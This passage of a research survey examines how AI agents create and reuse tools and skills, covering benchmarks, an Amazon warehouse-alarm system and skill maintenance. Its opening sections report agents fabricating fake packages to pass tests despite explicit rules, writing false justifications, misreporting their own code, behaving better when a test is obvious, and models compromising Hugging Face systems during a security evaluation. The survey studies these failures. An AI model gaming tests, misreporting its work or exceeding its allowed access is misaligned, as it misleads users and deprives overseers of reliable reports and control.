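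None of the remedies stopped agents from installing the control repository, and no agent reported a problem with it. This is reassuring, but the control came with a documented preparation script, so a difficult but possible installation would better test whether the remedies make agents give up too early.

### Returning to Repo2Run and SetupX

Matter then added the most successful combination to the two full systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, using Qwen3.5-Plus and the same two impossible repositories. MinimalSetupAgent uses structured tool calls for every action, whereas Repo2Run extracts commands from the model's written reply and SetupX expects replies in the JSON data format. Matter therefore tried the combination both as another text action and with all actions converted to tool calls.

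| System | Version | Cheated (of 16) | Reported the problem (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run | Original | 15 | 0 |
| Repo2Run | Remedy as a text action | 16 | 0 |
| Repo2Run | Remedy with tool calls | 13 | 4 |
| Repo2Run | Remedy with tool calls and MinimalSetupAgent's prompt | 0 | 16 |
| SetupX | Original | 15 | 0 |
| SetupX | Remedy as a text action | 7 | 9 |
| SetupX | Remedy with tool calls | 0 | 16 |

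One Repo2Run agent with tool calls both cheated and reported the problem. In SetupX, changing the interface alone made the remedy work. Repo2Run also needed a different prompt, because its original prompt strongly emphasises passing the tests and the harness repeats this goal after every step. Matter removed this reminder and replaced the prompt with a shorter one at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment which change mattered most.

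The remedy was worded the same way in every modified version, yet the number of cheating runs in Repo2Run ranged from 0 to 16. A developer therefore can't assume that a rule that works in one harness will work in another.

### How far the results reach

There is strong evidence, at least for Matter's repositories, that these agents fabricate when they are not told not to. Without a remedy, MinimalSetupAgent fabricated in all 32 runs, and the two full systems did so in 30 of 32. The evidence that the remedies work is weaker. An agent that cheats 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of 16 independent runs. The full systems were also tested with only one model, and on the same repositories that Matter had used to choose the remedy.

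The study doesn't show how often real research software depends on something that nobody can obtain. Its packages were imaginary and its repositories were small, although the behaviour also occurred in nonebot2, a larger project. Neither of the main models was among the strongest available in November 2026.

Newer models may cheat less, but their cheating rates are hard to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark that tempts agents to take shortcuts. In one environment, adding a sentence identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a few days' work, but they raise the possibility that a model behaves better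 in an obvious test than in real use.

### Deception, misreading or a predictable result

A fabricated package can mislead a user, but calling it deception implies that the agent intended to mislead. Matter's outcome measure can't establish that intent, because it counts every pass on an impossible repository as cheating, including any run in which the agent openly described its stand-in.

Some agents may have misunderstood the task. According to the guide in one of Matter's repositories, another process normally installs the missing package when it prepares the machine. The agent concluded that it had to supply the package itself, and wrote, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." Without a rule against stand-ins, that would be a poor but understandable reading of an instruction to set up the environment.

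The agent is less likely to have misunderstood the rule here, because the rule was in the prompt and the agent had already mentioned it twice. In another run, the agent quoted the rule and acknowledged that it should report a failure. It then described its stand-in as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires" and began to build it.

The success criterion explains more of the results. Repo2Run calls for passing tests at every step, and a stand-in is the only way to get them without changing the tests. When Matter removed this pressure but kept the remedy, the same model stopped cheating on the same repositories. But pressure from the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since MinimalSetupAgent fabricated just as often when instructed only to report the test results. The models seem to have a strong tendency to finish the job, which a harness can strengthen or restrain.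 Training and evaluation may contribute to this tendency, since benchmarks for tool use rarely reward stopping (*AgentAbstain*, 2026).

This tendency can have much more serious consequences than a fake package. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal security evaluation in July 2026 compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says one cause was that the models rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. It is expanding its use of training graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

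The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can't settle their intent. SetupX requires a written thought with each action, so its logs record that an agent mentioned the rule and what it wrote just before breaking it. But the written justification may not have caused the action, because the model may have already been set to build the package and only added a reason.

A plausible justification can also fool another model. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, the instructions told Claude Opus 4.1 to stop using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test still required the value under an old name. The model passed the test and explained this as backward compatibility. A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

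Sometimes the written account is false. Fable 5.2's code contained different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and the differences changed what its solutions did. The model's descriptions of those solutions looked honest, so peralice at first thought the benchmark's graders had wrongly accused it of cheating.

When an agent installs software, a harness could check where each package came from. It would require a person to approve any package that the agent wrote during the run and that had no download record and no source code in the original repository. This would catch a stand-in like the ones in Matter's study, whether the agent had misread the task, made an excuse or lied. It wouldn't catch an edited test, so the harness would also have to compare the test files with the originals.

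## Whether a tool that worked once will work again

A tool can be wrong even if every package it needs is genuine. When an agent finishes a task with a new tool, it knows at most that the tool gave an acceptable answer this time. It doesn't yet know whether the tool has conformance and so would give correct results on held-out inputs.

Suppose an agent has to add up the times in a work log, and the current entry is "1h30m". It writes a tool called to_minutes that finds the numbers in the text, multiplies the first by 60 and adds the last. For "1h30m", this correctly gives 60 + 30 = 90. For "2h", the first and last numbers are both 2, so the tool returns 120 + 2 = 122 instead of 120. The tool raises no error, and 122 is a believable number of minutes.

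If every entry in today's log has both hours and minutes, the agent completes the task. It could complete a hundred more such tasks without exposing the fault.

### How errors build up over several steps

Suppose a job takes five tool calls, each call is right 95% of the time, and one wrong result spoils the job. If the failures are independent, the job succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten calls, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

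Failures aren't independent if they share a cause. If a job needs five calls to succeed and each is 95% reliable, the job's success rate is between 75% and 95%. It is 95% if all five calls fail on the same awkward inputs, and 75% if no two calls fail on the same job.

The bigger danger is that the 95% doesn't apply. It is an average over the inputs someone tested, and an earlier step can change which inputs the next one receives. For example, to_minutes handles "2h0m" correctly, but if a tidying step shortens this to the equivalent "2h", to_minutes returns 122. Each step may have passed its own tests, and running the job again would give the same wrong answer.

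### What EvolveTool-Bench found

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *EvolveTool-Bench*, measured both task completion and conformance. Their benchmark groups tasks into sessions of 11, and the agent's library starts afresh in each session. Most tasks involve invented data formats, which a model can't have learned in training. Every task has a role:

| Role | Tasks per session | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
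| Seed | 3 | Using the tools supplied at the start |
| Gap | 2 | Writing something new |
| Variant | 2 | Reusing a tool on a related problem |
| Compose | 1 | Combining tools |
| Regress | 1 | Whether an earlier capability still works |
| Adversarial | 2 | Handling unusual inputs |

They compared five protocols, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025:

- No-Evolution has only the supplied tools.
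- One-Shot writes new tools without testing them.
- EvoSkill-style writes strategies in plain text instead of code.
- CREATOR-style decides whether it needs a tool, then writes and rewrites it.
- ToolMaker-style runs each tool, diagnoses failures and rewrites the code.

Average task completion ranged from 0.29 to 0.36, and no protocol was reliably better than the others. These scores cover the 51 tasks, from eight sessions, whose answers a program could check exactly. An earlier version of the paper covered all 99 tasks, and Haiku completed about two-thirds of them. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy narrowed the analysis because giving credit for plausible-looking answers can inflate the score.

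They then repeated the experiment with the three protocols in which the agent writes tools, saved each tool's code, and ran it on 10 to 22 inputs the agent had never seen.

| Protocol | Tools kept | Tools with no correct results | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | 119 | 119 | 0.000 |
| ToolMaker-style | 19 | 19 | 0.000 |
| CREATOR-style | 84 | 77 | 0.049 |

Of the 222 tools, 215 scored zero, yet the agents completed about a third of their tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy explain that each task tests a tool only on the one call it needs, so a tool that works on that input can pass, as to_minutes did. Another likely reason is that many tasks didn't depend on the new tools, since agents that created none did about as well.

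### Wrong answers or mismatched interfaces

A tool can score zero because it computes the wrong answer, or because it expects input or returns output in a different form from the one the tests use. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute the zeros to wrong answers, pointing out that their own hand-written tools pass all the tests. Haiku also wrote a record-checking tool that passed all of its tests in each of three repetitions, and the tools that failed often ran without crashing.

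This shows that the tests can be passed, but Kaliyev and Maryanskyy don't say whether the agents knew which input types and output format the tests would use. Running without a crash is also weak evidence that the interface matched, because in a separate trial with the larger Claude Sonnet, several tools caught every error and returned an ordinary-looking value instead. One of them, compute_crc32, returns −1 if its input isn't raw bytes. If the tests supplied text, it would return a wrong answer every time without crashing, which fits its scores of 1.00 for robustness and 0.00 for correctness.

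That tool's zero may have another explanation. The benchmark tests each tool against the capability that its task was supposed to produce. Compute_crc32 calculates a checksum, a number used to detect damaged data, which may be only one step in decoding a file. If so, even a perfect checksum function would fail tests meant for the whole decoder.

The 215 zeros are therefore probably a mix of wrong answers and mismatches, in unknown proportions. A program that relies on a fixed interface couldn't use any of these tools, but an agent that reads a tool's documentation before calling it might be able to use some of them. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), another benchmark of tool creation, separates the two problems. It scores how closely a tool's interface matches a reference, whether the tool passes unit tests, and how well a fixed agent solves tasks with it.

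The results are also weak evidence about the original CREATOR and ToolMaker. ToolMaker, which did well on TM-Bench, normally wraps an existing repository. Here the adapted version had to write code for unfamiliar formats from scratch, using a small model. Some of Sonnet's tools did better, passing half of their hidden tests. But Sonnet also wrote a file decoder that failed on all 12 hidden inputs, in a session where the task-completion score was 0.95.

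### Skills that agents write in advance

Stronger models have also produced reusable material that made their results worse. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, which are written procedures, on 87 tasks from eight fields. Skills prepared by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. In a further test with three of these combinations, the agent wrote its own skills and then attempted the task using only those.

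| Harness and model | Pass rate without skills (%) | Change with people's skills (points) | Change with the agent's own skills (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | +24.8 | −11.5 |

The run records suggested several reasons. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, or writing them took effort away from the task. In other cases it used the skills, but they contained wrong information written as if it were certain.

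The size of the loss is uncertain. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, the average loss was only 1.3 points in the first version of SkillsBench. The models and tasks changed between versions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

These agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no experience to draw on. The experiment shows that models are bad at writing useful advice for themselves in advance, but not that an agent should throw away code it has already debugged and used.

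### Helper programs within one repair

Live-SWE-agent writes code at a more useful moment, when it has already started work and knows what it is missing. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, built it on mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines in which the model can only run shell commands. They added instructions for writing helper programs, and a reminder after every step to consider whether a new one would be useful. These are the percentages of 500 reported software bugs that each version fixed:

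| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 |

The average cost per bug rose by at most 12 cents, and with GPT-5 it fell by a cent.

The gains may come from tools that report when they fail, such as a file editor the agent wrote. The standard command sed reports success even if the text it was meant to replace isn't in the file. The agent's editor prints a warning in that case, so the agent no longer treated a failed edit as successful.

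The improvement is modest but consistent across four models. Some of it may come from the reminder, which also prompts the model to pause and think. Xia and colleagues told the agent that its programs didn't need to be general, so the results don't show whether the programs would work in another repair.

### Tools that agents keep for new questions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Yunjue Agent Tech Report*, tested tool reuse with an agent that started with an empty library. It worked through the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems, and ended with only 97 tools. The most heavily used tools across all their benchmarks did general jobs, such as searching the web, fetching a page or evaluating a formula. The researchers then reused the library on four other benchmarks.

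| Benchmark | Accuracy, starting empty (%) | Accuracy, starting with the library (%) | New tools, starting empty | New tools, starting with the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 73.5 | 74.6 | 34 | 23 |
| FinSearchComp | 65.0 | 65.4 | 18 | 8 |
| xbench-ScienceQA | 76.5 | 80.2 | 13 | 0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 59.7 | 60.6 | 16 | 0 |

The library made little difference to accuracy, but the agent had to write far fewer new tools. A separate test with GPT-5 on 200 questions showed a larger benefit from keeping tools. Agents that kept them scored between 47.5% and 51.5%, compared with 40.0% for an agent that wrote fresh code for every question. The kept tools ran without an error more than 99% of the time, compared with 82% for the fresh code.

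Li, Yang and colleagues rely on such errors to decide which tools need fixing. They argue that "a program either succeeds or throws an exception", but to_minutes returns a wrong answer, 122, without throwing an exception.

Yang and colleagues tested this method against their own system, TEAL, which builds the data analysis library described earlier, where a tool has to be useful when the agent reruns a question. They built one library with TEAL and another with the Yunjue method, using its released code. They then froze both libraries and gave them to Sonnet 5 to answer new questions about the same collections of files, with a limit of 15 steps per question.

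| Library | Accuracy on KramaBench, 53 questions (%) | Accuracy on LakeQA, 80 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 35.8 |
| Yunjue method | 66.8 | 25.8 |
| TEAL | 72.5 | 57.5 |

On LakeQA, the agent did worse with the Yunjue library than with no library. One of the library's tools searched the files line by line, and the system had kept it after a single successful search. In the test, 121 of its 126 calls timed out, which used up steps that the agent needed to reach an answer. Yang and colleagues designed TEAL and chose the step limit, so the comparison may favour their system, but the timeouts still show that a tool can work once and then mostly fail.

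TEAL's best tools saved a lot of work. One searches a catalogue of all the files, which took about four minutes to build. With it, the agent found the 2018 violent crime rate for Albany County within four steps in all three attempts. Without it, the agent took nine or ten steps and chose the wrong table in two of three attempts.

The benefit depended on how many steps the agent had. With 10 or 15 steps, TEAL helped all four models Yang and colleagues tested, and Sonnet 5 gained 30.4 points on LakeQA with 10 steps. With 20 or more, libraries built under the same limit sometimes made the agent slightly worse, but libraries built under a tighter limit still helped. At 30 steps, Sonnet 5 scored 59.6% on LakeQA without a library, 64.2% with one built under a 30-step limit and 68.3% with one built under a 20-step limit. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent with plenty of steps can solve most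 questions without a tool, so rerunning a question doesn't show whether the tool is any good.

TEAL provides the best evidence here that reuse works, because its library was fixed before the agent saw the test questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend the same design, comparing an agent with and without a retained change on held-out tasks. A passing test shows only that a program works under the conditions checked, not that the agent has improved. TEAL's library also helped in three other harnesses, by 2.6 to 16.3 points on KramaBench. But the test used new questions about the same files. If someone renames or replaces files, the catalogue will be out of date until the system rebuilds it.

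### When the library grows

An agent can become less accurate when it has too many tools to choose from, even if every tool is correct. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of tools available to Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, from 30 to 240. Accuracy fell to 34.5% when the model was shown all 240, but stayed at 53.8% or higher as the number grew when it was shown only a selection suited to the type of task. Larger models may handle long lists better.

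Their method, LOTS, chooses the selection by measuring how much the model's answers depended on each tool. It keeps an answer fixed, removes one tool's output from the record, and calculates how much less likely the model would be to give the same answer. The score for tool s is

I(s) = L(answer | full record) − L(answer | record without s),

where L is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. LOTS averages this score over many requests of the same type and keeps the tools with the highest averages.

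The score measures how much the model relied on a tool's output, not whether the output was correct. If the model based its answer on the wrong value, 122, that `to_minutes` returned, removing that output would make the final answer less likely, so the faulty tool would get a high score.

Other systems keep the library itself small. After each batch of questions, the Yunjue agent groups tools that do similar jobs and has a model merge each group into one tool. Shen and colleagues do this between tasks, and also discard tools that the agent rarely uses or that often fail. With this step, their agent's average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 83.2% on a benchmark of 959 problems. The resulting library had 207 tools, and the agent used 93.1% of them at least once in testing.

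These are good results, but how often a tool is used is an imperfect guide to whether to keep it. A tool for end-of-year accounts may look useless for eleven months, and a popular tool can give a wrong answer every time someone enters a round number of hours.

*Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes a stricter rule. Its library holds at most 500 tools, and the system rejects any new tool whose similarity to an existing one is above 0.8. This keeps out near-copies, but a corrected tool is usually a near-copy of the faulty one. A library with this rule could keep the to_minutes that returns 122 and reject the repair.

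Merging and repairing tools can also break things that used to work, which is called a regression. If a model merges to_minutes with a similar tool that returns seconds, every program that expects minutes will get a number 60 times too large. Engineers usually guard against this by saving inputs and results from earlier uses and rerunning them after every change. Someone has to check the saved results first, because if one of them wrongly lists "2h" as 122 minutes, a correct tool will fail the test.

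### Stronger checks than tests

One way to check more inputs is to write a second version of the tool independently and compare the two on thousands of generated examples. A second version can also expose mistakes in the tests. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran their hand-written tools, they found two test entries that no tool could have passed. The comparison misses faults that both versions share and faults that appear only on kinds of input the generator never produces.

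A formal proof can cover every input. An engineer writes a precise statement of what the program should do, called a specification, and then proves that the program always satisfies it. A program called a proof checker confirms each step. Writing these proofs used to be extremely slow, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write proofs, so an agent could try to prove properties of each tool it makes.

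A proof guarantees only what its specification covers. Suppose an agent proves that its file converter can't crash with a memory error on any file up to a set size. That would rule out a class of dangerous bugs, but it wouldn't show that the converted files are correct or that larger files are safe.

The specification can also leave out the case that matters. An engineer could prove that, for all whole numbers h and m, to_minutes turns "h hours and m minutes", written in the log's format, into 60h + m. The proof would be valid because the tool's fault affects only entries with a single number, such as "2h". The specification would have to include such entries to catch the fault, and an engineer who thought of them could also have tested them.

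Proofs work best for tools whose correct output can be defined exactly, such as file converters and parsers. Nobody can define exactly what a correct tumour outline is for every possible scan. For a tool that outlines tumours, a proof could show that the wrapper passes the right file and settings to the underlying program, but checking the outlines would still require scans that radiologists have labelled and the agent has never seen.

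## What production use requires

A tool that passes held-out tests may still not be ready for production use, which begins when people rely on its results in their ordinary work. Production use adds five requirements that a demonstration can ignore:

- The inputs keep coming. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time will probably get through a demonstration with ten questions, but at 1,000 calls a day it gives about 20 wrong answers.
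- Answers have to arrive in time to be useful.
- Errors cost something. A wrong reading may send workers away from a place that needs them.
- Data sources change. Another team can rename a field or switch its units without telling the tool's owner.
- Someone has to answer for failures. That person needs to know which version of the tool ran and on what input, and needs a way to switch it off.

Agents in production can often take minutes to respond. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams whose agents serve real users. Of the 53 survey respondents who answered a question about delays, 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer. Only five of the 20 teams needed real-time answers, for instance because their agents talk to people on the phone. Most of the others ran agents in the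 background, where a few minutes still compares well with the time a person would take.

### Amazon's warehouse alarms

In July 2026, engineers at Amazon described an agent that diagnoses alarms at a warehouse's outbound docks. It follows a standard operating procedure (a written set of instructions) with 44 steps, each of which checks data from the building. One step requires a collector belt to be empty enough before the procedure allows a cut in staff.

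The data come from several monitoring systems, which the agent reaches through MCP servers. In the original design, a main agent worked through the procedure and passed individual checks to a sub-agent. The sub-agent wrote new code each time to fetch the data and do the calculation, so the same check could run slightly different code for every alarm. This code made up half of the text the two agents produced.

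The engineers' system now writes a tool for each recurring check before deployment, and the live agent calls it. If a tool fails, the agent can still write fresh code as it did before, so the failure delays the alarm's diagnosis but doesn't prevent it.

### How the system makes a tool

The system starts with past alarms for which the engineers have the correct answer to the step. The sub-agent first investigates a few of them in the ordinary way, by writing code. The system records the code, the format of the data the sub-agent found, its answer, and whether that answer was correct. The engineers call this record the data-collection trace.

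Next, a model called the tool-maker reads the written step and the trace, and writes a function. The system runs it on labelled cases. If the function fails any of them, the model writes a short diagnosis and then a corrected version, for up to three rounds. ToolMaker has a similar loop, but works from a single example without a correct answer.

The engineers measured how much the trace and the repair loop each contributed. A tool passed only if it gave the right answer on every held-out case for its step, which is a strict test of conformance. These are the percentages that passed, averaged over 30 runs (10 for the first column):

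| Model that wrote the tools | Written procedure only | With trace | With repair loop | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 75.7 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 94.5 |
| GLM-5 | 76.8 | 83.4 | 88.0 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 74.2 | 71.6 | 79.9 | 81.1 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.7 | 65.8 |

Amazon uses GLM-4.7 as its tool-maker. The trace and the loop each clearly helped both GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, but they helped the weaker models less. Qwen3 235B sometimes incorrectly inferred from the trace which columns the data contained, and then wrote tools that crashed.

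A stronger model may not need the trace for accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.3% with ten rounds of repair and no trace. With the trace and three rounds, it reached 94.5% and used 29% fewer tokens.

The engineers give two examples of how the trace helps. One step should return "true" when there are no violations, but the models kept adding a condition that the count must be above zero. When the sub-agent made the same mistake on a sampled alarm, the trace marked its answer wrong, and the tool-maker stopped adding the condition. In other steps, the tool-maker's first drafts rounded a number before comparing it with a threshold, so a reading of 80.4, for example, would not exceed a limit of 80. The sub-agent's code didn't round, so the tool-maker had a correct version to follow.

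### A repair that made the code worse

The repair loop can also replace nearly correct code with code that follows the wrong rule, as it did with the belt check. The procedure calls for an average over the five minutes up to the latest reading, calculated separately for each quarter of the belt. The first draft did this but left out any reading exactly at the start of the five minutes, and it failed six test cases. Two rounds later, the model had replaced the five-minute average with a ten-minute one, which failed fewer cases but no longer followed the procedure.

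For example, suppose one part of the belt has a reading every five minutes and counts as empty enough if those readings average at most 50% full.

| Readings at 9:50, 9:55 and 10:00 | Correct average (last two) | First draft (last one) | Later version (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 70, 40 | 55, too full | 40, empty enough | 53.3, too full |
| 90, 50, 30 | 40, empty enough | 30, empty enough | 56.7, too full |

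If most test cases resemble the first row, the later version will look like an improvement, but on a day like the second row it would wrongly block a staffing change. A loop that counts failures can't detect this error without a test case like the second row.

### The written procedure was the limit

The procedure implied that the reading at the start of the window counted but didn't say so explicitly, and a human engineer might have asked about it. To see how much such gaps mattered, the engineers tried two changes with the full system. Adding more labelled cases raised the pass rate from 94.5% to 96.5%. When they also clarified the procedure, it rose to 99.9%.

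Surprisingly, most of the remaining errors came from unclear instructions rather than the model's limits. But the engineers reached 99.9% on a procedure they had already debugged by studying the steps that still failed, so a new procedure would probably start lower. They also point out that people have to clarify a procedure, since only its author knows what an ambiguous step should mean.

The engineers didn't have enough people to label all the cases by hand, so experts explained the logic of each step and the engineers wrote a program that applied it to historical data. The pass rates therefore measure agreement with that program. It couldn't serve as the live tool because it reads complete historical records, while live data arrive in a different format and often have gaps. Still, the tool-maker didn't save anyone the work of coding the logic in this experiment. The engineers expect the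 tool-maker's main advantage over handwritten tools to be in maintenance.

A company could manage with far fewer labels. With five labelled cases per step, 91.8% of the tools passed. The engineers also tried a version without labels. The tool-maker wrote ten candidates for each tool, and the system treated the majority answer among the candidates and the sub-agents' investigations as correct. This version reached 91.6%, or 99.1% with Claude Opus 4.7 and the clarified procedure. Using one candidate instead of ten lowered the score by 8.6 points, so most of the benefit came from comparing independent attempts.

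### Speed and errors after deployment

In production, the tools reduced the median response time by 42%. Amazon doesn't disclose the actual times, so the time saved per alarm could be seconds or minutes.

The engineers measured errors by running the complete agent three times on each of 1,500 historical alarms, with and without tools. They tested two models that they had trained to imitate successful runs by GLM-4.7. With tools, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% for Qwen3 32B and from 1.7% to 0.8% for GLM-4.5-Air, or about ten fewer wrong diagnoses per 1,000 alarms for each model. Neither improvement is likely to be due to chance.

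The engineers attribute the gain to consistency, since a fixed tool does the same calculation every time. That fits GLM-4.5-Air, which became more accurate at the individual checks, better than it fits Qwen3 32B. Qwen's accuracy on the checks barely changed (99.7% without tools and 99.6% with them), but it became better at identifying causes and choosing actions. Perhaps the tools' short, uniform answers were harder to misread.

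Short answers also made a simpler design possible. In a separate experiment, the main agent called the tools directly instead of through a sub-agent. This cut the median response time by a further 62%, with an error rate of 0.7%, about the same as with the sub-agent.

### When the library pays for itself

Building the library with GLM-4.7 took about 800,000 tokens. In production, Qwen3 32B wrote an average of 14,998 tokens per alarm without tools and 6,225 with them, a saving of about 8,800. Dividing the cost by the saving gives the break-even point:

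800,000 / 8,800 ≈ 91 alarms.

The two figures may not count the same thing. The saving covers only output tokens, the text that the models write. The engineers don't specify which tokens they counted for building the library, so that figure may include the text that the tool-maker reads. If it does, 91 is too high. Counting only output tokens would lower the building figure, and counting all tokens would probably raise the saving, because an agent that takes fewer steps also rereads its own record less often. If the building figure is output only, 91 is right. Either way, the library should save as many tokens as it took to build within about 91 alarms.

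Breaking even on money would take longer, because the tool-maker is a larger model than the one that handles the alarms. If its tokens cost five times as much, the break-even point would be about 455 alarms. A busy warehouse might still reach that quickly.

Neither estimate includes people's time. Experts had to explain the steps, and engineers had to write the labelling program, clarify the procedure and review the tools. This work probably cost much more than the tokens. Because of this work, the approach would make little sense for a check needed only twice a year.

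Rebuilding one tool, however, takes few tokens. If the 800,000 tokens cover 44 tools of similar difficulty, each takes about 18,000, and the agent saves that many over roughly two alarms.

### Data that changes underneath a tool

After deployment, the tools helped the engineers find three inconsistencies in the data they relied on:

- A field had one data type in the offline system and another in production. Freshly written code had adapted to the difference without anyone noticing. The fixed tool raised the same error every time, which made the cause easy to find.
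- One data service reported all events so far, while the procedure asked only about events that were still active. The tool passed its offline tests but then said "yes" suspiciously often in production.
- Another service switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so that 75 became 0.75.

A crash revealed the first fault. The other two were more dangerous because the tools kept running and returned plausible answers. For example, if a tool checks whether a value is above 70, a switch from 75 to 0.75 changes the result from "yes" to "no" without causing an error.

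A monitoring agent found both of these faults. The system logs the version, inputs and outputs of every tool call, and the monitoring agent reads the logs in batches. It can detect a shift in a tool's results even when each one looks normal by itself. But it can do this only after the tool has given some wrong answers, and a change that affected a few rare cases might not shift the overall pattern enough to detect.

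Engineers can catch some of these differences earlier through shadow running, in which a new tool processes live inputs but nobody acts on its answers. They compare its answers with the existing method's and release the tool only once they understand why any answers differ. Shadow running could have exposed the service that counted old events, because the offline tests and the live system differed from the start. It couldn't have prevented the switch to decimals, which another team made later.

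When the monitoring agent flags a tool, the system writes, tests and repairs a new version. This version goes live only after it passes the held-out cases and a person reviews and approves it. The engineers require this approval because they can't guarantee that the automatic checks would catch every failure. The agent isn't tied to any particular version, so engineers can deploy a tool or return to an earlier version by changing a setting. They hadn't needed to return to an earlier version when they described the system.

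Written skills go out of date as well. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) compared the reuse of skills before and after changes to the environment, in four task settings with two models. Skills that had once helped could lower performance by more than 10 percentage points compared with having no skill, or raise the cost of a task by nearly 40%. In other cases the agent succeeded as often as before but the skill saved less work, which a company that monitors only success rates would miss.

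Soatto's remedy, like Amazon's process, starts with evidence that something has changed. The system replays checks saved from earlier successful runs, without further calls to a model. If the results conflict with the skill, it repairs the affected part and tests the update, or rebuilds the skill if a small repair isn't enough. This raised accuracy by up to 67 points compared with using the outdated skill.

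Rewriting a skill without such evidence can make it worse. Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had models revise experts' skills repeatedly without trying any tasks or receiving any feedback. After thirty rounds, agents using the revised skills scored an average of 15 points lower on SkillsBench. The revisions first lost the knowledge that the model wouldn't have written by itself, which is much of what makes an expert's skill valuable.

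### How the research prototypes compare

Neither ToolMaker nor Paper2Agent had to meet all five requirements of production use, so it would be unfair to criticise their developers for any they missed. The comparison is still useful to anyone thinking of deploying a similar system.

| Requirement | ToolMaker and Paper2Agent | Amazon's system |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated inputs | 42 held-out calls for ToolMaker, 30 questions in Paper2Agent's main test | 1,500 historical alarms, then live use |
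| Time limits | Paper2Agent measured its speed against other agents | Median response time fell by 42% in production |
| Costly errors | A ToolMaker function returned a wrong p-value without warning | Labelled cases, human review and monitoring |
| Changing data | Saved code stays the same, but outside data may not | Monitoring of logged results, then a rebuild |
| Someone answerable | Users judge the results themselves | A person approves each version |

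Amazon's system meets more of the requirements partly because its problem is easier. Its tools do short calculations on familiar data, and experts can identify the right answer. With a tumour-outlining program, the underlying code is unfamiliar and labelled scans are expensive. Amazon's engineers have deployed their approach on only one type of alarm and don't claim it will work for less structured instructions.

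Logging would be the easiest requirement to add to a research prototype. If the system logged the tool's version, inputs and outputs for every call, a laboratory that later discovered a wrong p-value could at least find the other results affected by the same error. Labelled cases are much harder to supply, because someone has to know the right answers.

### Products that write and keep skills

Several companies now offer ways for agents to build on past work. The best-documented example is Skill Optimization in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) describes how it works. Skill Optimization produces skills rather than tools, and the agent keeps the tools it already had.

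In one example, a retail agent received a request to cancel a $33 order placed four hours earlier. The agent promised a full refund, but its instructions included a $5 fee after two hours, so the correct refund was $28. No error appeared in the logs, and other conversations from the same week contained the same mistake.

Skill Optimization looks for such patterns in a sample of recent runs. A model labels each run as acceptable or in need of improvement and writes lessons from it, with quotations as evidence. The system discards any quotation that it can't find in the record, and any lesson that has no quotations left. This removes invented quotations, though a model can still draw the wrong lesson from a real one. A planner then decides which skills to update or create.

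Each candidate skill goes through quality checks and a security scan, and the product saves accepted skills as versions that nobody can edit. It attaches a skill to a live agent only if a developer decides to use it, and the developer can return to the previous version.

On Microsoft's internal benchmarks, the skills improved agents by 9.2 points on average. Customers may see smaller gains, because the system compares results on runs it didn't learn from only if they have set up an evaluation. For those without one, Skill Optimization can generate its own scoring guide. In Microsoft's tests, this guide correctly indicated whether a skill helped or hurt in 31 of 35 runs. In the other four, a team relying on it could have adopted a harmful skill or rejected a helpful one.

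GitHub also treats skills as files that teams can review and reuse. *Build once, run on any agent* (Griffiths, 2026) explains that tools and permissions remain specific to the program that runs the agent. A team can therefore share a skill without sharing access to its systems, but the skill may behave differently in a program with different tools.

Some companies build the improvement process themselves. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (2026) presents a development pattern that other developers can copy from Warp, a coding software company. Developers who use such a pattern decide for themselves how to test a change and who approves it.

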